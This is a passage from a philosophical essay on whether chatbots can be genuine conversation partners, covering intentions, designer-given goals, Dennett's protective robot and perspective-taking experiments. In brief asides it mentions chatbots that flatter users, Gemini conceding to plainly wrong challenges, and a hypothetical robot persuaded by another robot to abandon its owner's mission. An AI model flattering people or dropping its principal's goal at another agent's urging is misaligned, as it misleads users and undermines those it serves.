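If Rapaport is right, the obstacle is at most practical, and improvements in chatbots since 2019 make even that obstacle look smaller. But his reply doesn't address the claim about goals. One of the book's reasons why humans succeed with language is that each speaker forms and interprets utterances using "his own intentions of the moment". A machine with a good enough model of language might have no intentions at all. However, if the point of intentions is to help people choose among possible replies, and the machine chooses well without them, it is unclear what the machine would lack. Anyone who denied that it was conversing would need a reason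 that doesn't depend on how good its replies are.

### Speaking as acting

Reto Gubelmann, whose proposal about norms of use came up earlier, gave a reason of this kind in 2024. His argument has four steps:

1. A speaker must be able to perform speech acts.
2. Performing a speech act requires intentions, because speaking is a kind of action and every action requires them.
3. Language models have no intentions.
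4. So language models are not speakers.

He uses "intention" to mean, roughly, a goal that the behaviour serves and that belongs to whoever is behaving. A man who offends his mother-in-law with a careless remark may be thoughtless, but offending her was not his goal. Most philosophers of action would accept that acting requires some kind of intention, so most of the dispute is about the third step.

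Gubelmann supports this claim by asking whether we can distinguish between a system malfunctioning and doing something wrong on purpose. A police officer can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number. If ChatGPT gives useless advice on hunting deer, he thinks we can only call it a malfunction, unless ChatGPT had set itself the goal of protecting deer. A rule its developers added to protect deer would not count as its own goal.

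This test is stricter than the argument it supports. The second step requires the speaker to have a goal of its own, but the test requires the speaker to have set that goal itself, and people often act on goals that somebody else gave them. Gubelmann defends the stricter requirement with Kant's distinction between mechanisms, whose purposes come from outside, and organisms, which have purposes of their own.

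Gubelmann also imagines an AI assistant that phones a Chinese restaurant for a racist customer. It corrects her grammar, replaces her slurs with neutral words and translates the order. He says the assistant intends nothing by this, since it isn't hungry and has no wish to spare the staff. But a human interpreter who made the same call wouldn't be hungry either. She would still have the goal of getting the order across, so the fact that the assistant isn't hungry doesn't show that it lacks that goal.

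### The tortoise in the sand

In his best-known comparison, Gubelmann likens ChatGPT to a tortoise whose tracks on a beach, by an enormous coincidence, spell out the solution to a problem troubling a woman walking there. The tortoise hasn't told her what to do, because it had no intention of helping her. Gubelmann accepts that ChatGPT is much more likely to give good advice, but thinks it would be just as misguided to say that ChatGPT was talking to her.

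A chatbot's advice differs from the tracks in an important way, because it depends on what the user asks. The tracks would have been the same if the walker had had some other problem, or if nobody had come along. Preference training presumably rewarded good advice too, so it is no coincidence when a chatbot's advice is good.

Reliability isn't the same as intention, though. A pocket calculator is more reliable at arithmetic than most people, and its makers designed it to be, but hardly anybody thinks it wants to tell us the answer.

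Suppose somebody uses lettuce as a reward to train the tortoise to scrape an arrow to the left when the tide is coming in and to the right when it is going out, so that walkers can tell which path is safe. Training has now made the arrows reliable. A walker who follows one has learned something from somebody, but it seems natural to say that the trainer told him, not the tortoise. The tortoise's goal is to get lettuce, which has nothing to do with the walker.

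So a weaker form of the comparison still holds. A trained system may give good advice because people need it and still have no goal that concerns the person it advises. Whether this is true of chatbots is harder to say than the original story suggests. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, finds it too convenient to dismiss them as speakers on the grounds that they have no goals. Fine-tuning and prompts arguably give them some, such as following instructions and avoiding inappropriate replies. Following this user's instructions would be a goal that concerns this user, and the tortoise has no such goal.

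### Grice's weaker requirement and a railway clerk

The only goal Grice required conversation partners to have was a common immediate aim. Their ultimate aims can conflict, as in his example of two people who mend a car together while each plans to strand the other, but he did not require such conflict, or require either person to have thought of an aim for himself. The common aim can be very slight. In a chat over a garden wall, it may only be that each person goes along with the other's passing interests for a while.

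If ordinary chat can consist of people temporarily adopting each other's goals, it would be strange to require everyone in a conversation to have independent goals. Grice still requires the parties to have aims, so his account doesn't support the claim that a system with no aims can converse, but he doesn't ask where the aims came from.

Suppose a passenger asks a station clerk, who only answers enquiries, whether he can still get to York tonight. She tells him that there is a train at 22.14 but that the last bus from York station will have gone. She raises no topics of her own, and the railway company gave her the goal of answering enquiries. But she has responded to what the passenger meant, since she saw that he might want to get home and not just to the station. It would be odd to deny that they had a conversation, even a short one.

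Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine with general dialogue ability must do more than react to a human, as it would in a series of questions and answers. They offer this as a test of general ability, and the clerk would pass it even though her exchange with the passenger looks like such a series. She could refuse to answer, lie, or complain about the weather. If the passenger said he was on his way to his father's funeral, she would probably stop talking about buses.

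A defender of the strong requirement can therefore say that the clerk has goals of her own even when they don't show, and that she chooses to answer. This is a good reply, but it changes the requirement from pursuing an independent goal during the conversation to being capable of taking one up. Denis's condition that the parties be able to change the direction of the exchange is similar. A recorded timetable would fail the revised requirement. A chatbot would pass if the mention of a funeral could change what it was trying to do, not just its wording.

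### Someone else speaking through the machine

Perhaps a chatbot doesn't need goals of its own because somebody else supplies them, as the trainer did for the tortoise. In 2022 Green and Michel developed a similar view from cases in which one person speaks for others, such as a representative announcing a city council's decision. They imagined a police robot whose neural network decides whether to fine a speeding driver or give him a warning, and argued that the robot performs a speech act when it announces its verdict. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes a passage in which they describe such systems as performing "proxy speech acts" on behalf of their engineers, while people or organisations bear the ultimate responsibility.

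Gubelmann objects that the robot cannot deliberately give the wrong verdict, as a human officer could. It isn't obvious that a proxy needs this ability. The council wants its representative to announce what it decided, and being able to misreport the decision doesn't help her speak for the council.

Philip Nickel, whom Löhr also quotes, thinks that responsibility for what a machine says lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He finds it absurd to hold a computer to a promise. Löhr agrees that this view of responsibility works for simple purchases. If a customer asks Amazon's assistant Alexa for chocolate and receives socks, Amazon rather than Alexa owes her an apology.

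Löhr thinks it fails for a more advanced assistant, "Alexa 2.0", which would keep learning from its owner for about a year after the sale. Suppose the assistant promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. Amazon can check that the program is working, but it had no control over this promise and had warned the owner to expect mistakes. Löhr concludes that the owner is entitled to hold somebody to the promise, but that no human or company is the right target. He thinks we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot, which he prefers, or admit that it isn't really speaking and that we have no words for what it does.

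Amazon has less of an excuse than this suggests. A shop that puts an untrained assistant behind the counter can't easily disown what that assistant tells customers, and Amazon would likewise have chosen to sell an assistant that made promises before it could keep them. Löhr accepts that Amazon would be liable if the errors continued after the learning period, but he regards that as a complaint about a defective product rather than about a broken promise to the customer.

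A proxy account also has difficulty explaining conversation, because it can identify someone responsible for the chatbot's words without identifying anyone the owner can talk to. Even if Amazon makes the promise, nobody at Amazon has heard what the owner said or can respond to it, and Amazon's staff may not know the exchange is taking place.

### Conversation as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that users often imagine the conversation partner. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he thinks a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but he holds that it is meaningful within a game of make-believe.

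He takes this idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who calls an object a prop if it determines what players in a game should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, and the intentions of whoever grew the banana don't matter. Similarly, when ELIZA produced the question "who else in your family takes care of you?", the user was to imagine that DOCTOR, the therapist ELIZA played, had asked it, and could presumably also imagine that DOCTOR wanted to know. The goals a conversation partner needs would then be part of the story, like the motives of a character in a play.

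Mallory uses this to reinterpret a famous episode. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of how easily such programs could cause delusions. Mallory points out that if the secretary had believed there was an intelligent being in the computer, she would have thought herself one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague there. People can respond emotionally to a program without being deluded, just as they can cry at a play.

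Make-believe can also teach people things. Mallory compares using chatbots to describing Italy as a boot, which helps people find a town on the arch. When Siri answers that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, the user imagines that somebody has told her so, and she learns a fact if the system is reliable.

Mallory limits his theory to the chatbots that existed when he wrote. He also accepts that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is a person, isn't pretending. For other users, his argument depends on make-believe being the only alternative to delusion. But if Stone and Stojnić are right that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings, a user can read "Ouagadougou" as the answer to her question without believing or imagining that anybody wanted to tell her. She would need to pretend only when she treated the program as interested in something, as the secretary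 may have done with DOCTOR.

### Having something to lose

In a passage that Löhr quotes, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn discuss the idea that people who make assertions risk a sanction if they get things wrong. Such a sanction might require that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They argue that LaMDA and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow fail the last requirement. Humans can mark down the chatbots' replies and feed the marks back to them, but on this argument nothing is good or bad for the chatbots because they have no interests of their own.

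On this view, pursuing a goal would not be enough, since a thermostat pursues a goal but a cold room isn't bad for it. However, the argument is conditional, and it's doubtful that sanctions have to work this way in every case. A dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still assert that he buried the money under the shed. The argument is also only about assertion, so it doesn't directly show that a chatbot can't ask a question or take part in a conversation.

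Piwek similarly proposes that any speaker has to care how other people assess what she says, and has to assess what they say in turn. In 2024 he asked two chatbots to multiply two large numbers and then challenged the results. Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong, while ChatGPT offered after each challenge to compute the answer again. Neither seemed to him to behave like a speaker who cared about its contribution. A newer chatbot that stood by a correct answer would do better on his test, but that wouldn't settle whether it cared or had only learned not to give in.

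### Being able to question one's goals

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In what Habermas calls *communicative action*, people try to reach an understanding so that they can coordinate what they do. He contrasts this with *strategic action*, in which people use words to pursue a goal, and which he considers the wrong model of communication. In communicative action, each speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate to say, and that she is sincere, and the others can challenge any of these claims. If a woman tells her flatmate, "You use more heating, so you should pay more of the bill," the flatmate can dispute the facts, the fairness of the demand, or whether the bill is really what is bothering her.

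According to Monti, a chatbot can't stand behind claims like these, because it has no experience of the world, no place in a shared social life and no inner states to be sincere about. He calls chatbots "linguistic machines" that can produce impressive communicative performances without being communicative agents. They also can't question their developers' guidelines. If developers ban certain words, chatbots can't use them, contest the ban or revise it.

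This objection differs from the complaint that a chatbot has no goals of its own. A salesman who thinks only of his commission has a goal that conflicts with the customer's, and on Habermas's account he is acting strategically. Giving a chatbot the same goal would bring it no closer to communicative agency, which requires being able to reconsider the goal in response to what the customer says.

The railway clerk also works under rules she didn't write, but she can complain to her manager, or decide that a rule is silly and ignore it. A chatbot can write a criticism of its own rules if a user asks for one. Monti could answer that this isn't contesting a rule unless the criticism can change what the chatbot does afterward. Even so, his standard is high. Haggling and sales talk are often strategic, and people who haggle respond to what the other person meant. A chatbot that couldn't question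 its goals couldn't join the cooperative search for understanding that interests Habermas, but that inability wouldn't stop it from haggling.

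## Whether goals given by designers can be a system's own

The idea that machines have no aims of their own is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer he never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If the same is true of every computer, a chatbot that tries to sell somebody a fridge is only carrying out an order.

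Turing (1950) replied that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital machine, including one that did originate things. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also rejected the complaint that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

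Turing's reply about learning is more relevant to chatbots. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the machine, so it would be strange to insist that the machine could do only what we know how to order it to do. This fits language models well, since engineers choose the data and the training procedure and then have to investigate what the model has learned.

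These replies deal with new ideas better than with new goals. A chess program may find a sacrifice that its programmers would never have considered, but it makes the sacrifice to achieve the goal they gave it, which is to win. Turing imagined a machine that starts its homework when the teacher tells it to, because its makers designed it to act directly on certain commands. He thought the machine might also produce some rules itself, such as not using a slow method when it knows a quicker one. But that rule only affects how the machine does the homework, which the teacher still assigns.

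Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. When engineers call a vehicle autonomous, they mean that it has some flexibility in how it pursues goals that somebody else sets. Even ChatGPT's unpredictability comes from random parameters that its developers chose to include. His concern is partly practical, because talk of AI agents draws attention away from the companies that build and use them.

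Rehak is right that randomness wouldn't make a goal the system's own. Tossing a coin to decide which football team to support doesn't make someone a keen supporter. But a predictable goal could still be the system's own, since a person's choices might be just as predictable to an observer who knew enough. The remaining claim is that a goal from outside can't be the system's own, and the most developed arguments for it come from thinking about living things.

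### Organisms and mechanisms

Gubelmann's requirement that a speaker set its own goals rests on Kant's contrast between mechanisms and organisms. A watchmaker decides what a watch is for and how it works, and somebody could calculate today where its hands will be on 28 December 2199. An organism organises the matter it is made of. Even a single cell maintains its membrane, takes in energy and repairs itself, and it dies when it stops. Nobody gave the cell the goal of surviving, so Gubelmann concludes that the goal is its own.

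Gubelmann admits that language models don't fit neatly on either side. Nobody writes the rules a model uses to translate a sentence, and during training parts of the model take on functions that no engineer assigned. In an early translation model, which took three and a half days to train, one part seemed to specialise in working out what pronouns refer to, a problem engineers had struggled with for decades. Gubelmann calls this ability to find one's own means *cognitive autonomy*. Language models lack what he calls *material autonomy*, a cell's ability to keep itself going, and *moral autonomy*, a person's ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing.

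Using this contrast to show that designers' goals can't be a system's own raises two difficulties. First, the cell didn't choose survival or think of it, so it is odd to say that it set itself this goal. If survival is the cell's own goal, that seems to be because the cell stops existing when it fails. Second, Gubelmann weakens the link between having goals and being alive. Kant expected the different kinds of autonomy to come together, but Gubelmann thinks language models already have one without the others, and he asks why moral autonomy shouldn't also appear without a living body. If it could, having goals of one's own would not require being an organism, even if every known example is one.

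Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give a more detailed account of what living things have that language models lack. They require an agent to meet three conditions:

1. *Individuality*: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
2. *Normativity*: its own activity makes some things good for it and others bad.
3. *Interactional asymmetry*: it is the source of what it does and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings according to those norms.

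Their example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes its own parts, including the membrane around them. Because it has to keep doing this, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. The bacterium itself swims to where there is more sugar. They explain the last condition with a hospital patient, who isn't the one acting even when a nurse does exactly what he needs.

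In their view ChatGPT doesn't maintain itself, and it isn't clear whether "it" means the text being processed, the network or the hardware. It mostly reacts to prompts, although they accept that a model is partly the source of what it does when it writes plans and then follows them. Above all, it doesn't generate its own norms. During training, engineers decide what counts as an error, and ChatGPT is at no risk if it gets something wrong.

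As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that language models can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when asked, but don't notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, because models that write out their reasoning often correct themselves partway through without being asked. But Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that training also supplied the standard of correctness, and that detecting a mistake is different from caring about it.

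People argue about films and correct each other's grammar even when their survival isn't at stake, so biological needs like a bacterium's don't explain much about conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a person is also a network of habits, which persist through use and produce their own norms. For example, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because doing good philosophy is part of who she is.

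This is closer to the goals people bring to conversations, but it makes biology less important, because a network of habits that sustain each other would not have to be made of cells. Chatbots have habits of a kind, such as apologising. A pianist's habits fade if she stops playing, but a chatbot's tendency to apologise doesn't depend on how often it apologises, because ordinary use leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A system that kept learning from what it did, like Löhr's imaginary Alexa 2.0, would be a harder case.

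Even requiring that an agent be at risk wouldn't rule out goals given by designers. Suppose a company builds a program that sells insurance and uses the commission to rent the computers it runs on. If it can't pay, its only copy is erased. Selling would then be good for the program in much the way that sugar is good for the bacterium, and the company would have given it both the goal of selling and the need to succeed. Barandiaran and Almendros could still object that the program doesn't produce its own parts, but that objection doesn't depend on where its goal came from.

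Their conclusion also depends on their theory of mind. They acknowledge that if thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, as a rival view holds, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. They also don't think that talking to ChatGPT is worthless. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", and say that a user can experience a genuine dialogue with it because she fills part of the missing partner's role herself.

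### A robot built to protect its owner

The best-known reply to the argument from design is a thought experiment by the philosopher Dennett (1988) in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. Suppose you want to see the 25th century. You can hibernate in a capsule until 2401, but something has to protect the capsule and supply it with energy for over four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to do it. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody wanted to build a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot that carries you inside it and can move out of danger.

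You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, recognise threats and deal with other people's robots, which may compete with it for fuel or be useful allies. It will work out subsidiary goals from its situation and its ultimate goal of keeping you alive. Some of these may take a century to pursue, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting you for another mission. To manage all this, it would need to track its own internal states, and it could report on them.

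Dennett's opponents, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Searle, would say that the robot only behaves *as if* it were planning and deciding. They distinguish original from derived *intentionality*, which here means being about something, not having an intention. A shopping list is about milk because somebody uses it that way, whereas a thought about milk is supposed to be about milk in its own right. On their view, any intentionality in the robot is derived, like the shopping list's.

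Dennett answers that if the robot's purposes are second-hand because they come from elsewhere, so are ours. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. The robot has its purposes because its owner wanted to survive, and we have ours because natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors' genes to spread.

Our interests can also diverge from what would spread our genes, just as the robot's projects can diverge from its owner's. A couple who decide not to have children may be doing nothing to spread their genes, even though their ability to make decisions evolved. It would be strange to conclude that the decision wasn't theirs.

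The philosopher Fred Dretske took a middle position, holding that engineers could build a machine that acquired original intentionality through learning, but not one that had it from the start. On this view, language models might qualify, since they owe nearly all their abilities to training. Dennett, following Fodor, objects that there is no clear moment when learning ends and a state's meaning becomes fixed. He adds that if learning can give a state its meaning within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do so over many generations. Chatbots do have something like a clear end to learning, since developers stop training a model and release it, but it is hard to see how the decision to stop could turn the developers' goals into the chatbot's.

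Dennett's view implies that there may be no definite answer about whose goal a chatbot is pursuing. He describes a drinks machine that detects American quarters. If somebody moves it to Panama and uses it to accept quarter-balboas, the same internal state registers a different coin. Dennett thinks that the purposes of our own mental states also depend on the part they play in a larger scheme, and that where two interpretations work equally well, there is no further fact about which is right.

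### Whether it matters that evolution intends nothing

Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, was surprised that philosophers dismissed or ignored his argument as too radical, since nobody disputes the biology behind it. But an opponent can accept the biology and still point to a difference that Dennett mentions. The robot's owner knew what she wanted when she built it, while natural selection has no foresight or goals. Since our goals, unlike the robot's, did not first belong to somebody else, it seems natural to say that they are our own.

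Sheepdogs test this answer, because shepherds deliberately bred collies to herd, while a wolf's urge to chase comes from natural selection alone. If a goal belonged to whoever intentionally designed it, the wolf's urge would be its own but the collie's would belong to the shepherds who bred its ancestors. Yet a collie that rounds up children clearly isn't doing it on a shepherd's behalf. An opponent could reply that the shepherds only modified an urge that wolves already had. But developers could say something similar, since preference training modifies patterns that a model has already learned from text.

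The answer also has odd consequences for chatbots that flatter users, since their designers probably never wanted them to. If a goal is a system's own when no designer intended it, then flattering people could be a chatbot's own goal but helping them could not, and a chatbot would have more goals of its own if its designers made more mistakes.

Training also falls somewhere between designing a robot and natural selection. Turing noticed this when he compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in the role of natural selection. The experimenter knows what good behaviour looks like but not which changes inside the machine will produce it. It would be surprising if exactly how much she had foreseen determined whether a goal was the machine's own.

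Another difference is that designers, unlike evolution, are often still around. If the robot's owner woke up early, she could change its mission or switch it off. Evolution has no such control over whether people have children. This difference may well matter, but it concerns who controls the goal now, not where the goal came from.

### Four tests of ownership

Whether a goal is an agent's own could depend on where it came from, whether the agent can assess and revise it, whether the agent adopted it because it served other goals, or whether somebody else keeps authority over it. A goal can meet some of these criteria and not others.

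The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a goddess, Diana, who designs a person's whole life in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens later. Diana wants a particular event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg in a woman, having worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie is rational and has excellent self-control, and when the time comes he does what Diana wanted because he has concluded that it is the best thing to do.

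Mele's question was whether Ernie acts freely and is responsible for what he does, but the case also tests the claim that conversation requires goals of one's own. Suppose Diana designed Ernie to buy a field. He asks his neighbour to sell it, she warns him that it floods, he asks how often, and they agree on a lower price. They have obviously had a conversation, and even someone who thinks Ernie isn't free should accept this. If the claim were true and a goal from a designer could never be one's own, Ernie would never have conversed with anybody. And since he knows nothing about Diana, any of us could be in his position, so none of us could be sure of having conversed either.

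In another of Mele's cases, a dean wants Beth, an easy-going philosopher, to work as hard as her colleague Ann. He hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's overnight. Many people feel that Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's isn't, although the two women now think alike. So the history of a goal can matter, particularly when somebody has wiped out earlier values. A model that has only learned to predict text has no obvious values to wipe out, so preference training looks more like what Diana did. Retraining a system that already had settled goals would be more like what happened to Beth. But even Beth could have a real conversation with a student about an essay the next morning.

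Monti complains that chatbots can't question their developers' guidelines, which suggests judging whether a goal is an agent's own by what the agent can do with it now. This test helps explain Dennett's example of a newly hatched cuckoo that tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. This removes its rivals for food, but the chick surely doesn't know this and can't consider whether to stop. The purpose seems less fully its own than a murderer's plan to get rid of a rival heir.

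People assess their goals using other goals and values, which also came from somewhere. A woman who gives up a well-paid job because it involves misleading people may have learned from her parents to care about honesty. Revision can therefore require that she is able to weigh one goal against another and act on the result, but not that she judges everything from a standpoint that owes nothing to anybody. Beth can do this too after the brainwashing, although she will be using the values that the brainwashers gave her. The test may also be too demanding, because a toddler's wish for a biscuit is her own even though she can't assess it.

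The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi proposed in 1995 that an autonomous agent adopts someone else's goal only when it believes that doing so will serve a goal it already has. Others can influence what it pursues by changing its beliefs, for instance by offering it a reward, but they can't give it a goal directly. Such an agent doesn't have to be selfish. A man may carry a stranger's suitcase upstairs because he wants a tip, or because he likes helping people.

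Dennett's robot would pass this test when it joined an alliance to help it protect the capsule. But the test can't show that protecting the capsule is the robot's own goal. It explains how an agent that already has goals of its own can make other goals its own. The first goals need a different account, since people don't adopt hunger, for example, to serve a more basic aim.

**Authority.** Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents by whether they act under a *mandate*, an authorisation to act on someone's behalf that this person can withdraw. An agent under a mandate is delegated, and an agent under none is autonomous, even if all its goals originally came from outside. For example, a driverless car is delegated if its owner chooses the destination and can override the trip. An agent built by another agent that keeps no authority over it is autonomous from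 the start. Ferreira distinguishes a mandate from the power to switch an agent off, which may belong to a different party.

A delegated agent can still take the initiative. In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant hears a colleague ask its user for a report by Friday. Nobody has instructed the assistant, but it sees that Friday is full, sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It leaves sending to the user because it isn't allowed to send messages without confirmation.

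Ferreira's paper is purely theoretical. Its classification is more useful for deciding who should answer for an agent than whose goals the agent has. While the owner of Dennett's robot is unconscious, she can't withdraw anything, so the robot arguably counts as autonomous. When she wakes in 2401 and can give it orders again, it becomes delegated, though nothing about the robot has changed. It would be strange to say that the robot had goals of its own for four centuries and lost them when she woke.

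### A salesperson and two chatbots

Nadia answers the phone for a shop that sells electrical goods. Her script requires her to offer every caller three years' insurance for £90. A man rings because his fridge has stopped cooling, and mentions that he is leaving it behind when he moves to Canada next month. Now suppose he had instead contacted the shop's chatbot, which has the same script in its instructions, or asked his own chatbot, which serves only him, to help get the fridge repaired.

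The immediate goal comes from somebody else in all three cases. Nadia's employer gave her the goal of selling insurance, and the shop gave its chatbot the same goal. The man's chatbot has the goal of getting his fridge repaired because its developer trained it to help users and he asked it to. Nadia has other goals that her employer didn't give her, such as paying her rent, but when it comes to selling insurance she is in the same position as the chatbots.

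When the man mentions Canada, Nadia can see that the insurance would be no use to him. She may decide not to offer it, and tell her manager later that the script needs changing. The shop's chatbot might not offer it either. If it stays quiet because its developer's rules against misleading people outrank the shop's instructions, one goal given to it has overridden another. But Nadia may also be acting on a goal she was given, if her dislike of cheating people came from her parents. A clearer difference is that Nadia will remember this the next time somebody emigrating rings. Unless the chatbot has a memory, it will start its next conversation with the same script and no record of what it concluded. The man's own chatbot would face a comparable choice if he asked it to invent a fault so that he could claim a new fridge.

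Nadia follows the script because she wants her wages, and she would stop if the shop stopped paying her. The chatbots get nothing in return. If training gave the shop's chatbot the goal of following instructions, then selling insurance serves that goal, but so would talking people out of buying it if the shop told it to. Any instruction it followed would then pass Castelfranchi's test. The test would mean more if the chatbot took on some goals and refused others because of something else it was trying to achieve. The same is true of the man's chatbot, which takes on his goals because they are his.

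Somebody can withdraw the goal in each case. The shop can change Nadia's script as well as its chatbot's, and the man can tell his own chatbot to forget about the fridge. If Ferreira's classification applies to people, Nadia is a delegated agent while she is at work. But her employer's authority covers only the insurance, not her wish to pay the rent or her curiosity about Canada. It is much harder to name anything a chatbot pursues that nobody has the authority to change.

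Like the railway clerk, Nadia can converse while pursuing a goal that her employer gave her, even though the employer can withdraw it. Whether someone has goals of their own also doesn't depend on whether those goals conflict with the other person's. The shop's chatbot is trying to get £90 from the man, and his own chatbot is trying to do what he wants, but that hardly makes the shop's chatbot the more genuine conversation partner. Anyone who wants to exclude both chatbots but include Nadia has to point to things she can do with her goals, such as giving one up for a reason and sticking to that decision the next day. A designer could, in principle, build a system that did the same.

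## What studies of people show about conversation

If conversation requires interpreting intentions and having goals of one's own, people ought to meet both conditions when they talk. A condition that ordinary speakers often fail to meet would be too strict. Psychologists have studied the first condition for decades, mostly by testing whether listeners take account of what a speaker knows. They have less to say about the second, because nearly everyone who talks has goals, but they have studied how well people can tell what their partners want.

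### Following instructions from someone who can't see everything

In the best-known experiments, a listener has to ignore objects that the speaker can't see. For *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Keysar, Barr and colleagues seated two people on opposite sides of a grid of sixteen slots, a few of which were closed on one side. The listener, a volunteer, moved objects as the other person, the "director", told her to. The director secretly worked for the experimenters and followed a script.

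In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles, but the smallest was in a slot hidden from the director. When he asked her to move "the small candle", he must have meant the medium-sized one, since he couldn't have known about the smallest. The listeners had briefly swapped places with him during practice, so they understood what he could see.

The twenty listeners still reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials, and in 17% they moved it. Nobody reached for the hidden slot when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. Eye tracking showed that listeners tended to look at the hidden candle first, and its presence delayed their final choice of the right one by almost a second and a half. In a second experiment, forty other listeners put the objects into the hidden slots themselves, so they almost certainly knew what the director couldn't see. They still reached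 for the wrong object in 20% of trials.

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argued from a similar experiment that adults have a sophisticated theory of mind but don't reliably use it to interpret other people. In one trial, "the tape" meant a cassette that both people could see, but the listener also knew about a hidden roll of sticky tape. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, report that 71% of the listeners tried to move a hidden object at least once in four opportunities, though the overall error rate was 30%.

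A listener who picks up the wrong candle has misunderstood the director, but she was still trying to do what he wanted. People often misunderstand each other and keep conversing. Keysar and colleagues suggested in 2000 that relying on one's own point of view is a sensible shortcut, because it takes little effort and the other person can usually correct any mistake. The errors are a problem for the view that understanding a remark always begins with working out what the speaker knows, but they don't show that listeners ignore intentions.

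Other eye-tracking experiments suggest that listeners take the speaker's view into account early. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, found that an object hidden from the speaker distracted listeners when it was identical to the one the speaker meant, but that listeners were always more likely to look at the object both people knew about. Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, found that listeners used the difference between shared and private information from the earliest moments.

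The second of these studies relied on how people use adjectives. Suppose a table holds a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and both people can see everything except the small box, which is hidden from the speaker. If the speaker begins, "Pick up the big...", the listener can guess that the next word will be "duck", because a speaker who could see only one box would just call it "the box". According to the summary in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, listeners in the experiment ruled out objects like the big box in this way before the speaker had finished.

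These results conflict less than they seem. Keysar and colleagues accepted in 2000 that knowing what the speaker can see might make a listener less likely to consider a hidden object, though the listener might still consider it. Heller and colleagues pointed out that the hidden objects in that study were also unusually tempting. For example, the hidden candle was the smallest of three, so it fit the words "the small candle" better than the medium-sized one the speaker meant.

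### Whether the script misled the listeners

Hawkins and Goodman thought the director's script partly caused the errors. A speaker who knows that her partner can see things she can't will usually choose her words carefully, saying "the cassette tape" instead of "the tape". The listener can then reasonably expect careful descriptions and pick the object that fits best.

To test this, they ran the experiment online with pairs of volunteers who typed messages to each other. Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 43% of critical cases when directors had to send the original scripted instructions, but in only 24% when directors could choose their own words. Independent judges also rated the directors' own descriptions as fitting the right object much better than the hidden one. Most of the remaining errors involved two difficult pairs of objects. For example, directors often wrote "hair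 brush" when one hairbrush was in view and another was hidden. Without those two pairs, the error rate was 10%.

A later paper, *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018), treats perspective-taking as work that the two people share. Each decides how much effort to make partly by estimating how much the other will make. Suppose a listener expects only one description in twenty to fit a hidden object better than the intended one. Checking what the speaker can see before every move would prevent only one mistake in twenty descriptions, which may not be worth the trouble. If half the descriptions are misleading, checking would prevent ten times as many mistakes. As this theory predicts, Hawkins and colleagues found that listeners with a scripted director made fewer errors as the game went on.

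Hawkins and Goodman concluded that the original errors were evidence for theory of mind, since they came from sophisticated expectations about speakers. That goes a little too far. A listener who had thought about what this director could see would have known that he didn't mean the hidden candle. Her expectation that people describe things carefully could be a belief about how speakers reason, or a habit picked up from years of hearing careful descriptions. The experiments do show that people adjust to a partner who keeps misleading them, which a fixed habit would not explain.

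### Whether the task measures theory of mind

A listener could also get every trial right by ignoring the closed slots, without thinking about the director's mind. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argues that high scores may therefore show only good selective attention. She cites a 2015 study by Santiesteban and colleagues in which people did about equally well whether a picture of a person or of a camera stood behind the grid. The researchers took this as evidence that adults rarely bother to think about mental states. Rubio-Fernández replies that neither picture had any mental states to think about, and compares the method to assessing a tennis player by having her hit balls against a wall.

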